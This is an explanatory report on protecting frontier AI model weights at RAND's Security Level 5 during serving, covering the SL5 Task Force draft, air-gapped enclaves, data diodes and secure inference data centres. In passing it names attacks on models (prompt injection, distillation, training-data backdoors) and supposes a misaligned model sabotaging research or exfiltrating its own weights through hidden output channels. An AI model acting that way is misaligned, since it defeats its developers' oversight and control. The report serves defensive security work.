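# Serving AI models at the highest security level: feasibility and open problems

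## What is Security Level 5, and what does serving a model involve?

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels of protection for the weights of advanced AI models, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). SL5 is for systems that could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

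Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, or serving. Serving is hard to reconcile with SL5, which calls for extreme isolation, because a model cut off from every outside network cannot answer anyone outside its own.

RAND concentrated on the weights because they are the product of all the expensive work of building a model. Estimates from the time put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that cost and need only two other things to run the model. The first is computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one, and four tokens make about three words). The second is the architecture, the design that the weights fit into, which a thief might work out from the weights themselves.

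Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets. They fill terabytes of storage, and most people who use a model never need to read them directly, whereas an engineer can remember a training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a parallel scale for secrets of that kind and calls the original levels "weight SLs" to distinguish them.

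### The five levels and their attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights. It then matched each security level to a class of attacker, defined by the individual operation rather than the country behind it. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can mount more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, while the fifth class covers only the handful that such a state cares about most.

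| Level | Attacker | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state resources |
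| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The 1,000 people in the last row include hackers and specialists in human intelligence and physical operations, with expertise years ahead of anything public. They also have legal cover and the power to intercept communications. An operation on that scale can bribe an employee, get one of its own people hired, tamper with hardware before delivery, or read secrets from the signals that electronics give off. It can also use a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about.

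Against such an opponent any single defence may fail, so RAND asks for redundancy. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if every other layer fails. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and all software comes from inside the organisation or from an exceptionally trusted source.

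How much protection these measures provide is a matter of judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Reflecting this doubt, RAND says that an SL4 system "can likely" thwart its attackers, but that an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The SL5 label therefore specifies the attacker more firmly than the measures, which RAND offered as a starting point rather than a standard.

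### The path of one request

According to the software company Red Hat, serving a model requires three things: the weights, an accelerator (the specialised chip that does the arithmetic, usually a graphics processor, or GPU) and an inference server (the software that manages incoming requests). Before the first request arrives, the operator loads the weights from storage into the accelerator's memory, which is already a sensitive boundary crossing.

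Then a user types a question. *From Prompt to Response* (2026), a technical walkthrough, follows a request through packaging, tokenization, scheduling and two phases of computation. For a public chatbot, with the crossings marked, the journey looks roughly like this:

1. The user's device sends the text over the internet to the operator. *Crossing: from a stranger's machine into the operator's network.* The operator has no say in what the text contains.
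2. A front-end server packages the text, often together with standing instructions from the operator. A program called a tokenizer converts the result into a sequence of numbers, one for each token.
3. The serving software routes the request to a machine that holds the weights, where a scheduler decides which requests run next. *Crossing: from the operator's general network into its most sensitive zone.*
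4. The machine's ordinary processor, known as the host, passes the tokens to the accelerator. *Crossing: onto the chip where the weights are.*
5. In the first phase, prefill, the accelerator processes the whole input and saves intermediate results in a working memory, the KV cache. In the second, decode, it predicts one token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so several share the work. *Crossing: from chip to chip, over connections that someone could tap.*
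6. Each new token goes back to the host, out of the sensitive zone and across the internet to the user, turning into text again on the way. *Crossing: the boundaries of steps 4, 3 and 1, in the outward direction.*

A real server does this for many people at once, grouping their requests into batches to keep the chips busy, as *LLM inference, from request to token* (2026) describes. An accelerator can therefore hold the model's weights and text from many strangers at the same time.

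The traffic crossing these boundaries is tiny compared with the model weights behind them. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, and a one-terabyte model is some 300 million times larger. RAND counted this size among its working assumptions because stealing terabytes is easier to notice or block than stealing a few pages. The difference in size also gives a defender some hope of letting answers out without losing the weights.

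### Why a model in use is harder to guard

An operator can keep a stored copy of the weights safe by encrypting it, locking the drive in a vault and letting nobody near it. But the model can't run from that copy while it stays encrypted, because the accelerator needs the weights in readable form to compute with them.

Designers can limit where data is readable. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose that data should enter and leave the accelerator encrypted and be readable only inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes related tools that make data readable only on servers that have been verified as trustworthy. Both approaches still leave a readable copy. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask for tamper protection around the chip's cores and memory,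 where data is unencrypted during computation.

Unlike a vault, the serving system around that readable copy accepts input from outside and sends output back. Several of the attacks in RAND's catalogue need only that exchange. A crafted prompt may trick the surrounding software into running code. An attacker may also ask the model a great many questions and train a second model on the answers, a technique known as distillation, or try to reconstruct the weights from the model's outputs. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how practical such AI-specific attacks were or would become, and RAND treated that uncertainty as a reason for concern.

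The usual remedy is a very narrow interface. For ordinary serving, RAND recommended one that accepts only text and returns only tokens, or the scores the model assigns to possible tokens. The interface has to be this strict because even a function that returns one weight at a requested position would let a program collect every weight by calling it repeatedly.

The other difficulty is that customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, which RAND noted limits how far a company can isolate it. SL5 puts security before availability, so if a service inside the isolated network breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it, however long the outage lasts. Serving at scale also requires copies of the weights on many machines, and every copy has to meet the same standard because a thief needs to steal only the least protected one.

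### RAND's answer in 2024

RAND considered five settings where a developer must protect a model: training, research, internal deployment, a public interface for outside customers, and installation on another organisation's premises. Its SL5 benchmark allowed two ways of keeping the weights in any of these settings.

The first was a completely isolated network. Moving anything out of it, even a document, would be rare and need approval from several people, and no more than 50 gigabytes in total could leave each month. RAND expected training to happen there, along with at least the research that needs direct access to the weights. Engineers would have to come to the machines in person.

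Serving did not fit this scheme, and RAND exempted it. The benchmark calls for full network isolation "except for production use", which covers internal deployment, public deployment and deployment on other organisations' premises. RAND still wanted production models kept inside a specialised tamper-proof device that would run the model but could not output its weights, modelled on the hardware security modules that banks and certificate authorities use for cryptographic keys. The device would sit in a protected environment built to SL4 rules, and its outside connections would add noise and delays to hinder attackers who infer secrets from timing.

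As far as RAND knew, no such device existed. RAND left open how the devices would exchange data quickly enough to run a large model, whether one device could copy weights to another when demand rose, and how to stop someone extracting the weights through a long series of permitted requests. It said that it had avoided measures requiring novel research, but the serving half of its benchmark came close to requiring it. RAND concluded that supporting production models at SL5 would take more research and development, and that achieving SL5 at all was "currently not possible". It also did not think that standard products and practices could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

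RAND has since revised this mid-2024 view. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, presents a design for SL5 facilities that only run trained models, and concludes that builders could implement it today with proven technology. RAND accepts that the facilities' limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access will rule out many uses, so the revised view applies only to some kinds of serving.

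### What isolation has to stop, and for whom

The 2024 benchmark covered only theft of the weights, including attempts to copy or imitate them. RAND deliberately left it to others to address tampering with the model and misuse through its normal interface. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds two more dangers.

An attacker who cannot steal the model may still sabotage it through its inputs. They could use training data to plant a hidden behaviour, write a prompt that overrides the model's instructions, or submit code designed to fool an AI code reviewer. Cutting the network connection prevents outsiders from prompting the model directly, but developers still bring in data and software from outside. The draft standard requires developers to hold all such material in a separate staging area and screen it before bringing it in. According to the standard, however, even the best available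 screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

The other threat is action by the model itself. A model whose goals differ from its developer's, or one that an attacker has compromised, might sabotage research or try to send its own weights elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a form of insider threat. Their first version contains no measures aimed specifically at it, because they assume that defences against states already address much of the problem. That assumption is reasonable for escape, since a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or a model is sending it. It is weaker for sabotage, since a model that writes code inside the isolated network is already past the outer defences and is authorised to work there.

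How serious each danger is depends on who uses the model, and discussions of SL5 often run three groups of users together.

The developer's own staff, and the AI agents working alongside them, can use a model without any request or answer leaving the sealed network. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have this internal use in mind, at a company close to automating its own AI research. They argue that at that stage, a leading model's value comes increasingly from internal research and less from sales. With no outsiders sending prompts, the model's own behavior makes up a larger share of the remaining risk.

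A closed group of outside users, such as a government agency, is small enough to vet, but its questions still have to reach the model and the answers have to come back. RAND intends its 2026 facilities for such users and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Serving the public is the hardest case. Anyone can open an account, and one attacker can open thousands. RAND's advice for SL3 already included watching for attacks spread across many fictitious users. A public service also needs a path from the open internet to the machines that hold the weights, even if that path passes through many filters.

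In 2024 RAND distinguished between research and production, which put a company's own engineers querying a finished model in the same category as public users. The 2026 draft standard places internal deployment inside the air gap, meaning that the system is completely disconnected from all outside networks.

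## What uses of a model does the SL5 standard allow?

The draft standard that the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026 allows staff and AI agents inside the developer's sealed network to use a covered model, meaning one the developer has designated as needing SL5 protection. Nobody can reach the model from outside. This partly answers a question that was unsettled when the group began work in March 2025, which was whether a model under SL5 could answer requests at all. Two months after that start, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, listed the problem as an open research question in the conference talk *Security*, asking whether inference could continue at SL5 or was "all just closed at that point".

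### Who wrote the standard, and how much it covers

The draft has six authors: Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and an engineer who goes by the single name Guy. Their group started inside a non-profit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes about 50 participants, and by March 2026 the technical side alone had 100, from AI companies, government security and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements list Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. According to the same section, contributors may not endorse everything in the document. The draft does not bind their employers.

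Version 0.1 deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips with particular security features and programmes for vetting staff, because the group wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company that had prepared would then need about six months to put SL5 into effect. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It reprints selected controls and adds what SL5 would require beyond them. Later versions will add most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so they may set rules for details of daily operation that this draft does not cover.

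*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates the online edition's latest update to 4 June 2026 but keeps the version number at 0.1. The rules on outside connections (SL5 Task Force, *Boundary Protection*) and on the innermost network (SL5 Task Force, *Isolation of System Components*) have the same wording as in March. According to MATS's page for prospective research fellows, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the group now calls itself a lab, is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with AI companies and wants help with the next version of the standard. The group describes its aim as SL5 for the companies' "core internal operations".

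### The network from the outside in

Under the standard, the SL5 Network, where the developer builds, trains and internally deploys its covered models, may not connect to any external network. Data from outside enters only through a physically separate staging area, after screening. Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a shielded space built to an adapted version of the rules for American intelligence facilities. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. Areas with no such path are "Black Zones" and can be in the same building, so an employee could query the covered model in a Red Zone and read email in a Black Zone next door.

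The SL5 Network can join data centres and offices in different places (the draft gives San Francisco as an example), provided that every site meets the same requirements. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series at each connection. The devices come from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. One practical reason to allow distant offices is that, as Thiergart said in the 2025 talk, leading engineers do not want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

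That convenience depends on long-distance links being secure. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such links can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryptors in a row. They raise it mainly because it affects training across several sites, but a remote office depends on the same kind of link. If the links can't be made secure enough, staff might have to travel to the data centre to use the model.

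The SL5 Network contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold the covered models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of a trained model) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) all happen in these enclaves. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. The draft does not yet specify whether an enclave also needs its own building, or whether a separate room or even a separate rack would be enough.

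A developer may run several enclaves at different sites, but no network may connect them directly. A copy of a covered model is far too large to pass the output cap, a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave, so it has to travel under guard on encrypted physical media. This is manageable for serving because the second enclave can answer requests on its own once the copy arrives, and the developer needs another delivery only when the model changes. Training one model across several sites is much harder because the sites must keep exchanging large updates. The draft suggests carrying these updates between sites once a day, but labels the idea speculative.

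Software inside an enclave runs only if the developer has tested it and signed it cryptographically. The draft also bans interactive coding environments there, so an engineer cannot try out commands in the enclave that holds the weights. Two people must approve operations on the weights. Keeping the enclave's software to a minimum follows a principle from Thiergart's talk that added complexity gives attackers more to exploit.

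The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", which is slightly misleading. The air gap separates them from the outside world, but each enclave connects to the rest of the SL5 Network through a controlled interface, which is the only way to send the model a question.

| Boundary | What may pass inwards | What may pass outwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outside world and SL5 Network | Data and software that have cleared staging and screening | Nothing over a network |
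| One SL5 site and another | Prompts, code and results, through paired encryptors | The same |
| SL5 Network and Weight Enclave | Requests to the model; tested and signed code | Answers and other results, up to the output cap; anything larger on encrypted physical media |
| One Weight Enclave and another | Encrypted physical media only | The same |

### An employee's question

Suppose a researcher in the San Francisco office wants to use the covered model to find an error in training code. The researcher leaves their phone outside, passes through a vestibule with interlocking doors and sits at a wired terminal in a Red Zone.

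Every point of access to the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, and only people with the highest of the draft's five staff clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted. The draft describes that clearance as one for custodians of the weights. Read literally, the rule would require an escort for almost every ordinary researcher who wanted to use the model.

The question then travels from the office through the paired encryptors to the data centre, still inside the SL5 Network. An application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another, passes the question and the code it contains into the Weight Enclave, where the weights remain throughout. There the signed serving software sends the question to the accelerators, and the model computes its answer.

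Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the draft suggests deleting these "thinking tokens" inside the enclave so that they don't use up the outbound allowance. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave. The answer goes through the output cap and back through the encryptors to the researcher's screen.

If the faulty code is also on the SL5 Network, the researcher can correct it at once. But version 0.1 has no procedure for releasing the answer, or any other output, from the network. Thiergart and colleagues count a covered model's outputs among the assets that need protection, because an outsider could use them for distillation or reverse engineering. A developer that wanted to publish a paper or sell software written with the model's help would need a release procedure, perhaps modelled on the rare, jointly approved transfers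 in RAND's 2024 benchmark.

### An AI agent's experiment

Automated AI research, the draft's main use case, involves far more traffic than a researcher asking occasional questions. The covered model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by issuing commands and reading the results.

An agent might, for example, need to test whether a new training method improves a small model. In the simplest arrangement, a program in the wider SL5 Network sends the task into the enclave, and the covered model returns code for an experiment. That code runs outside the enclave, in a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges elsewhere on the SL5 Network. The program then sends the results back to the model as the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the agent has an answer.

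The draft lets this experimental code run without full human review, because reviewing every step would remove much of the speed that makes automated research attractive. This is defensible because the covered model runs in the same zone as its weights, while the commands it writes run in a separate zone on machines that cannot read those weights. A faulty or malicious experiment could still damage other work on the SL5 Network, so the confined machines need tight limits of their own.

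An agent that writes code all day also produces much more text than an employee does, and all of it counts against the output cap. One of the draft's remedies is to send out only a high-level plan and have a less capable model outside the enclave turn it into code. How well this works depends on how much of the covered model's advantage is in planning. If the advantage is in writing difficult code or spotting why an experiment failed, the developer loses part of it by handing the work to the weaker model. The draft includes no test of how much would be lost.

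Experiments on the covered model itself are slower. To fine-tune that model or examine its internal computations, the agent's code needs the weights, so the developer must test and sign the code before it enters the enclave. The agent can't edit the code there and rerun it. Under these rules, a company could therefore iterate quickly on small models but would have to plan its work on the largest ones in batches. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this slows research. MATS lists "benchmarking researcher productivity" behind an air gap among the projects the SL5 group wants fellows to take on.

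AI companies already use some of this isolation, but at an earlier stage, while a model is being trained. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training clusters cut off from the internet at the network and cloud perimeter. When employees start using a model for practical work, OpenAI gives it broader access and relies increasingly on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the system around it. The SL5 draft would keep the air gap at that point. No leading company appears close to SL5 overall. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

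### Who cannot use the model

The general government control on network boundaries requires an organisation to put its publicly accessible systems in a separate subnetwork and to choose physical or logical separation. The SL5 draft marks that choice "Not applicable" because the SL5 Network contains no publicly accessible systems.

Together with the ban on external connections, this rules out offering a covered model through a public chatbot or an API for paying businesses. Encrypting the customer's connection or vetting the customer would make no difference, since the connection would still lead outside. Thiergart and colleagues drop RAND's 2024 exemption for serving and allow no use outside the air gap.

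The draft does not discuss closed groups such as government agencies, which fall between these cases. An agency's existing classified network would be an external network, so the developer could not connect it. But the SL5 Network may include distant sites, so a developer could in principle build a compliant room for the agency, clear the staff who work there and treat the room as another of its own offices. Version 0.1 does not forbid this, but it would bring the agency's users inside the developer's security perimeter. They would need the same vetting as the developer's staff, and a spy among them would pose the same risk. RAND's secure inference data centres are a more direct attempt to serve such users.

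AI companies have recently tried a looser form of restricted access. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to about 50 approved security partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. If Mythos had been a covered model under the SL5 draft, none of those partners could have connected to it from their own premises, and the defensive work would have had to happen inside Anthropic's sealed network.

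The same episode also supports the draft's caution. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June 2026 proposal for stronger protection of internal models, reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day the partner programme opened, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The account concerns use of the model and does not mention stolen weights, but many attacks on the weights also require the ability to send the model prompts.

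### Would a company keep its best model to itself?

Excluding the public is acceptable only if the developer can afford it. Thiergart and colleagues think internal research will come to outweigh sales. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI might be one or two years from autonomously building its successor. Both statements are about what the models will be able to do, and don't show that the research would bring in more money than sales. The draft offers no figures on that.

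Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear view on what AI companies would do with models that can speed up AI research. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

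The interviewees' reasons fit the draft's argument fairly well. Twelve mentioned the danger of helping competitors. Ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a chip that is serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One of them guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make it wasteful to sell that capacity near cost.

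But ten interviewees raised financial pressure as a reason for release. One, a startup founder, said that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. This is a difficult objection to the draft, because companies must pay for the computing power for automated research before the research produces anything. Investors can cover that spending for a while. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at $852 billion and notes that recent funding rounds went mainly into computing. But investors who pay such prices presumably expect a product at some point.

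The interviews can't settle who is right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, many of whom they found through publications on self-improving AI or through recommendations. The interviewees usually used "internal" to mean withheld from commercial release, so a government might still have access. Expecting companies to hold models back also doesn't show that the companies would benefit from it.

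Since then, companies seem to have delayed models or limited who can use them more than they have withdrawn them from the market. Anthropic restricted Mythos to partners, and OpenAI reports holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Such a delay costs some revenue. SL5 protection would be a much larger sacrifice, because a company could not sell the model while it was covered, and no company has yet done this for security.

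The draft leaves a loophole because the developer decides which models it covers. Thiergart and colleagues refer to capability thresholds but set none. A company that depends on selling its best model could set the threshold just above that model's capabilities. It could then keep the model that a foreign state most wanted to steal on ordinary servers and still comply with every rule. The public exclusion is strict for covered models, but the company has a financial reason to postpone designating a model as covered.

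### Selling a weaker model instead

The obvious compromise is to keep the best model inside the company and sell a lesser one. An academic interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to train a large model, withhold it and distil it into cheaper models for their customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends a similar division in security, with stronger protection for internal models that pose more risk than the public one, such as versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The recommended level for these models is roughly SL4, which would leave more room for outside connections than SL5.

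The SL5 draft places lower-risk models outside the Weight Enclaves but still within the SL5 Network, behind the same air gap. There they can write code from the covered model's plans or handle routine work without using up the output cap. This provision covers only where to run models internally, not serving them to customers.

The draft rules out public access to covered models, but it does not forbid a separate public service that runs an uncovered one. Its protections apply only to covered models, the research behind them, and their inputs and outputs. A company could therefore run an uncovered model on an ordinary internet-connected network, even in a Black Zone of the same building, as long as no network path led from there to the SL5 Network.

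The company would have difficulty producing the weaker public model. If it distils that model from the covered model, it trains on outputs that the draft protects because they allow distillation. The finished weights would then have to leave the SL5 Network, and an attacker might hide other data in so large a transfer. Version 0.1 has no rule for such a release. The company could instead train the public model separately outside the network, but the draft also protects research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, so the company would have to use methods it was willing to expose.

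The plan would also make computing power harder to allocate. A company that serves customers and runs research on one pool of chips can shift capacity between the two uses as demand changes. With an air gap, it would need two separate pools and could not use spare capacity in one to relieve a shortage in the other. The inner pool would also require accelerators with special security features.

The developer also has to choose how much weaker the public model should be than the covered one. If it is nearly as good, customers will keep paying, but a thief who steals it from its less protected servers gets most of what SL5 was supposed to guard. Theft matters less if the public model is much worse, but a competitor that sells its best model can then take the customers.

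## Can a data centre for inference alone be built to this level?

RAND concludes that a data centre could be built to this level today if it only serves models. It calls such a site a secure inference data centre (SIDC). RAND also recommends that builders start detailed design and prototyping, so its conclusion is based on the components rather than on a working facility. If RAND is right, a government agency could query a model without joining the developer's own sealed network. Under the SL5 draft, joining that network is the only option.

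### Why serving alone is easier to seal

A data centre used only for inference takes in model weights and never needs to release them, whereas a training site must eventually send out the weights it produces. When the hardware wears out, the operator can destroy it on site. An inference site therefore needs no outbound route large enough to carry a model's weights, and any transfer of that size out of the site is theft.

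Inference software also changes less than research software. Researchers rewrite their code constantly, and some of that code has to read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want security standards that preserve the productivity of AI development, so their Weight Enclaves accept new code whenever the developer has tested and signed it. Serving a model repeats the same calculation on different text, so an operator can install the program once, remove the tools for changing it and send most of the engineers away.

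Serving is harder to secure than training in one respect, because a training cluster can shut out every outsider, while a serving site must accept text from users and send text back for as long as it operates. These channels are few and simple, but an attacker may well be able to use them.

A few months before the SIDC report, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young worked through these trade-offs in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). To work out how to protect an AI data centre from a state attacker, they used STPA, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses to prevent and only later considers particular threats. They listed the steps the centre performs, cut every step and feature it could do without, and defined what each remaining controller was allowed to do. Their choices closely match the limits RAND later conceded for SIDCs.

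| Design question | Comer and Young's choice | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Delay-tolerant, intermittent | Users may have to wait, and the service may pause |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No remote repairs; the model cannot search the web |
| Design approach | Custom, special-purpose | More design work, but fewer functions to attack |
| Flow of materials | Restricted physical inputs | Spare parts and new models arrive rarely |
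| People | Minimal presence on site | Fewer potential spies, and slower repairs |

Comer and Young thought of the data centre as a factory, with a known product and a short list of things that go in and out. They saw limited benefit in the usual alternative of adding security controls to a general-purpose system.

### Realms, diodes and circuits

RAND's design first divides the system into strictly separated parts, or realms, to contain faults. Software that reads incoming messages is the most likely to receive a malicious one, so it should run where it cannot reach the weights. An attacker who takes over that software still has to break into the next realm.

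RAND combines this partitioning with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A common type sends light along an optical fibre, with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No command or software flaw can make the receiving end transmit, because it has no transmitter.

Messages between realms follow protocols, which are fixed rules about what a message may contain and what the receiver does with it. RAND wants builders to prove mathematically that these rules have the intended effect, which is called formal verification.

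RAND calls its overall method "concept-to-circuit". It emphasises minimal, purpose-built features, with formal methods for the components that most need to be trustworthy. An engineer would start with a function the facility must perform, such as accepting a question, then design only the software, and then the electronics, needed to perform it.

*AI Security at Scale* (Keys and Yuen) examines memory flaws in widely used inference programs, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. These programs load model files that other people created. They turn numbers in a file into memory sizes and addresses, and may accept each number as valid without checking whether the combination is safe. A data centre that runs one model in one fixed format could leave out most of the code that interprets such files.

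### One question in, one answer out

These parts could fit together in several ways. In a simple layout with separate realms for intake, computation and release, a government analyst's question might travel as follows:

1. The analyst's computer puts the question into a fixed format with a length limit, a request number and a cryptographic signature that identifies the sender.
2. The inbound diode carries the message to the intake realm. No confirmation can come back, so the sender includes extra data for repairing errors, or sends the message several times.
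3. The intake realm checks the signature, length and format. It discards a faulty message and has no means of telling the sender why.
4. Another diode carries the text to the realm that holds the weights, where the accelerators compute an answer.
5. The answer passes through a further diode to the release realm, which has no access to the weights. Software there removes everything except plain text, counts the bytes against the output cap and holds the message until a scheduled time.
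6. The outbound diode carries the answer to the analyst's computer, which uses the request number to match it to the question. If nothing arrives, the analyst has to ask again.

On an ordinary network connection, traffic in both directions uses the same hardware and software. The receiver constantly sends replies that acknowledge data, request missing pieces or signal the sender to slow down. An attacker who takes over the receiver can hide stolen data in those replies, or open a new connection to the outside. If data enters through a diode instead, an attacker who controls the receiver cannot send anything back through it.

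The outbound diode prevents anyone from bypassing the intake checks by sending commands in through the exit. It can't stop secrets from leaking, since its purpose is to let data out.

Together the links still form a loop, so an attacker who can submit questions and read answers can adjust each question based on the last answer, just as on a public website. Distillation would therefore still work through a pair of diodes, and malicious software beside the weights could hide data in answers that the release realm permits. The operator does gain a single exit, where hardware can fix the format and rate of everything that leaves.

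Even if all output leaves through a single exit, a compromised machine might hide secrets outside the visible text, in the delay between two messages, in small variations in the electrical signal or in the header that labels a message for the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway device that removes all three hidden channels. The device is mainly meant to let an outside auditor check what an AI data centre has been computing, but an SIDC's outbound link would need much the same protection.

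*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) gives a formal argument for the inbound half. It describes an AI terminal that receives data over a one-way link and runs its model locally, and proves that a remote attacker has no network channel to the terminal, so network worms can't spread to it. The proof follows almost directly from the absence of a network connection. It assumes that the hardware hasn't been tampered with and that the attacker never comes near the machine, while SL5 has to deal with tampered hardware and bribed staff. The terminal gives its output optically to someone in front of it, which would not help a remote user.

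Two details of their work still matter for an SIDC. Srinivasan and Vasu list three ways to make a link one-way: a receiver with no transmitting circuitry, a certified data diode, or an ordinary internet connection with outgoing traffic disabled in software. An attacker who took over the machine could re-enable outgoing traffic, so the software option seems too weak for SL5. They also point out that harmful content can arrive even over a perfect one-way link, such as a message that overflows the decoder's memory or a compressed file that expands until the system runs out of space. Their remedy is to verify the sender's signature before processing anything else. This blocks messages from unapproved senders, but if an attacker has taken over an approved analyst's computer, the malicious message will carry a valid signature.

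### What military systems have already shown

Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use cross-domain solutions, which are controlled ways to work across networks of different classification levels. Some give an operator two computers to switch between. Others keep the domains separate on one workstation, or use data diodes that let information pass only from a less secret network to a more secret one.

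A 2021 prototype from the US Air Force and two universities comes closer to RAND's proposal. In *vCDS*, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues built a crossing on seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose code is mathematically proven to behave as specified. A kernel is the core program that controls what all other programs can reach. The less secret and more secret sides ran as separate virtual machines. Data moved up to the more secret side through a one-way channel, and anything coming down had to pass a guard, a filter that enforces the security policy.

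The prototype moved about 327 million bytes per second from the low side to the high side, 19% less than an ordinary Linux program. When the high side also processed the data, the rate fell to about 151 million bytes per second, 30% less than on Linux. Even the lower rate would allow some 50,000 three-kilobyte prompts per second, so a verified crossing need not slow down a text service. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could enter in under two hours. It could leave just as quickly if the outward link were as fast, so that link has to be far slower than the inward one.

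Daughety and colleagues acknowledge the gaps in their prototype. Nobody had a method to verify that the configuration on top of seL4 was correct, and that configuration included the diode, which is a region of shared memory that the software treats as one-way. A hardware diode would remove this weakness. The proof also did not cover the processor's memory encryption. The prototype's guard checked that data had not changed in transit and filtered network packets by features such as source address. Deciding whether a fluent paragraph conceals part of a model is much harder, and the prototype does not show how to do it.

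Other cross-domain products might be better evidence, but few outsiders can examine them. As Daughety and colleagues complain, US defence and intelligence agencies control most of the equipment and standards, and vendors don't release their evaluations for independent checking. Calling the technology "proven" therefore relies partly on the judgement of its government users.

### What a proof can cover

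Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification, an exact statement of what the design should do. Unlike testing, which tries examples, a proof covers every case within its assumptions. For an SIDC's release realm, the assumption might be that the chip works as its designers intended, and the specification might be that no more than a set number of bytes leave per hour. The proof would show that no sequence of inputs can make the design exceed that number. RAND's Kathleen Fisher and Amazon Web Services' Byron Cook discuss how assumptions, specifications and proofs combine in *The Great Security Update*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

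Limits of this kind are among the most promising targets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists verified bounds on how much data a machine or AI agent can send out, along with interfaces that programs cannot bypass and audit logs that are provably complete. It also warns that strict interfaces between AI agents would require verified compilers or runtime systems, the software that turns a programmer's code into running instructions. Without verification, this software could turn a correct program into incorrect instructions.

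Verifying the model-serving software itself is more ambitious. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, argues that inference has an unusually clean specification for such a large system, because the next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens. He and colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL have started Keystone, a project funded by the British research agency ARIA to verify serving software against that function.

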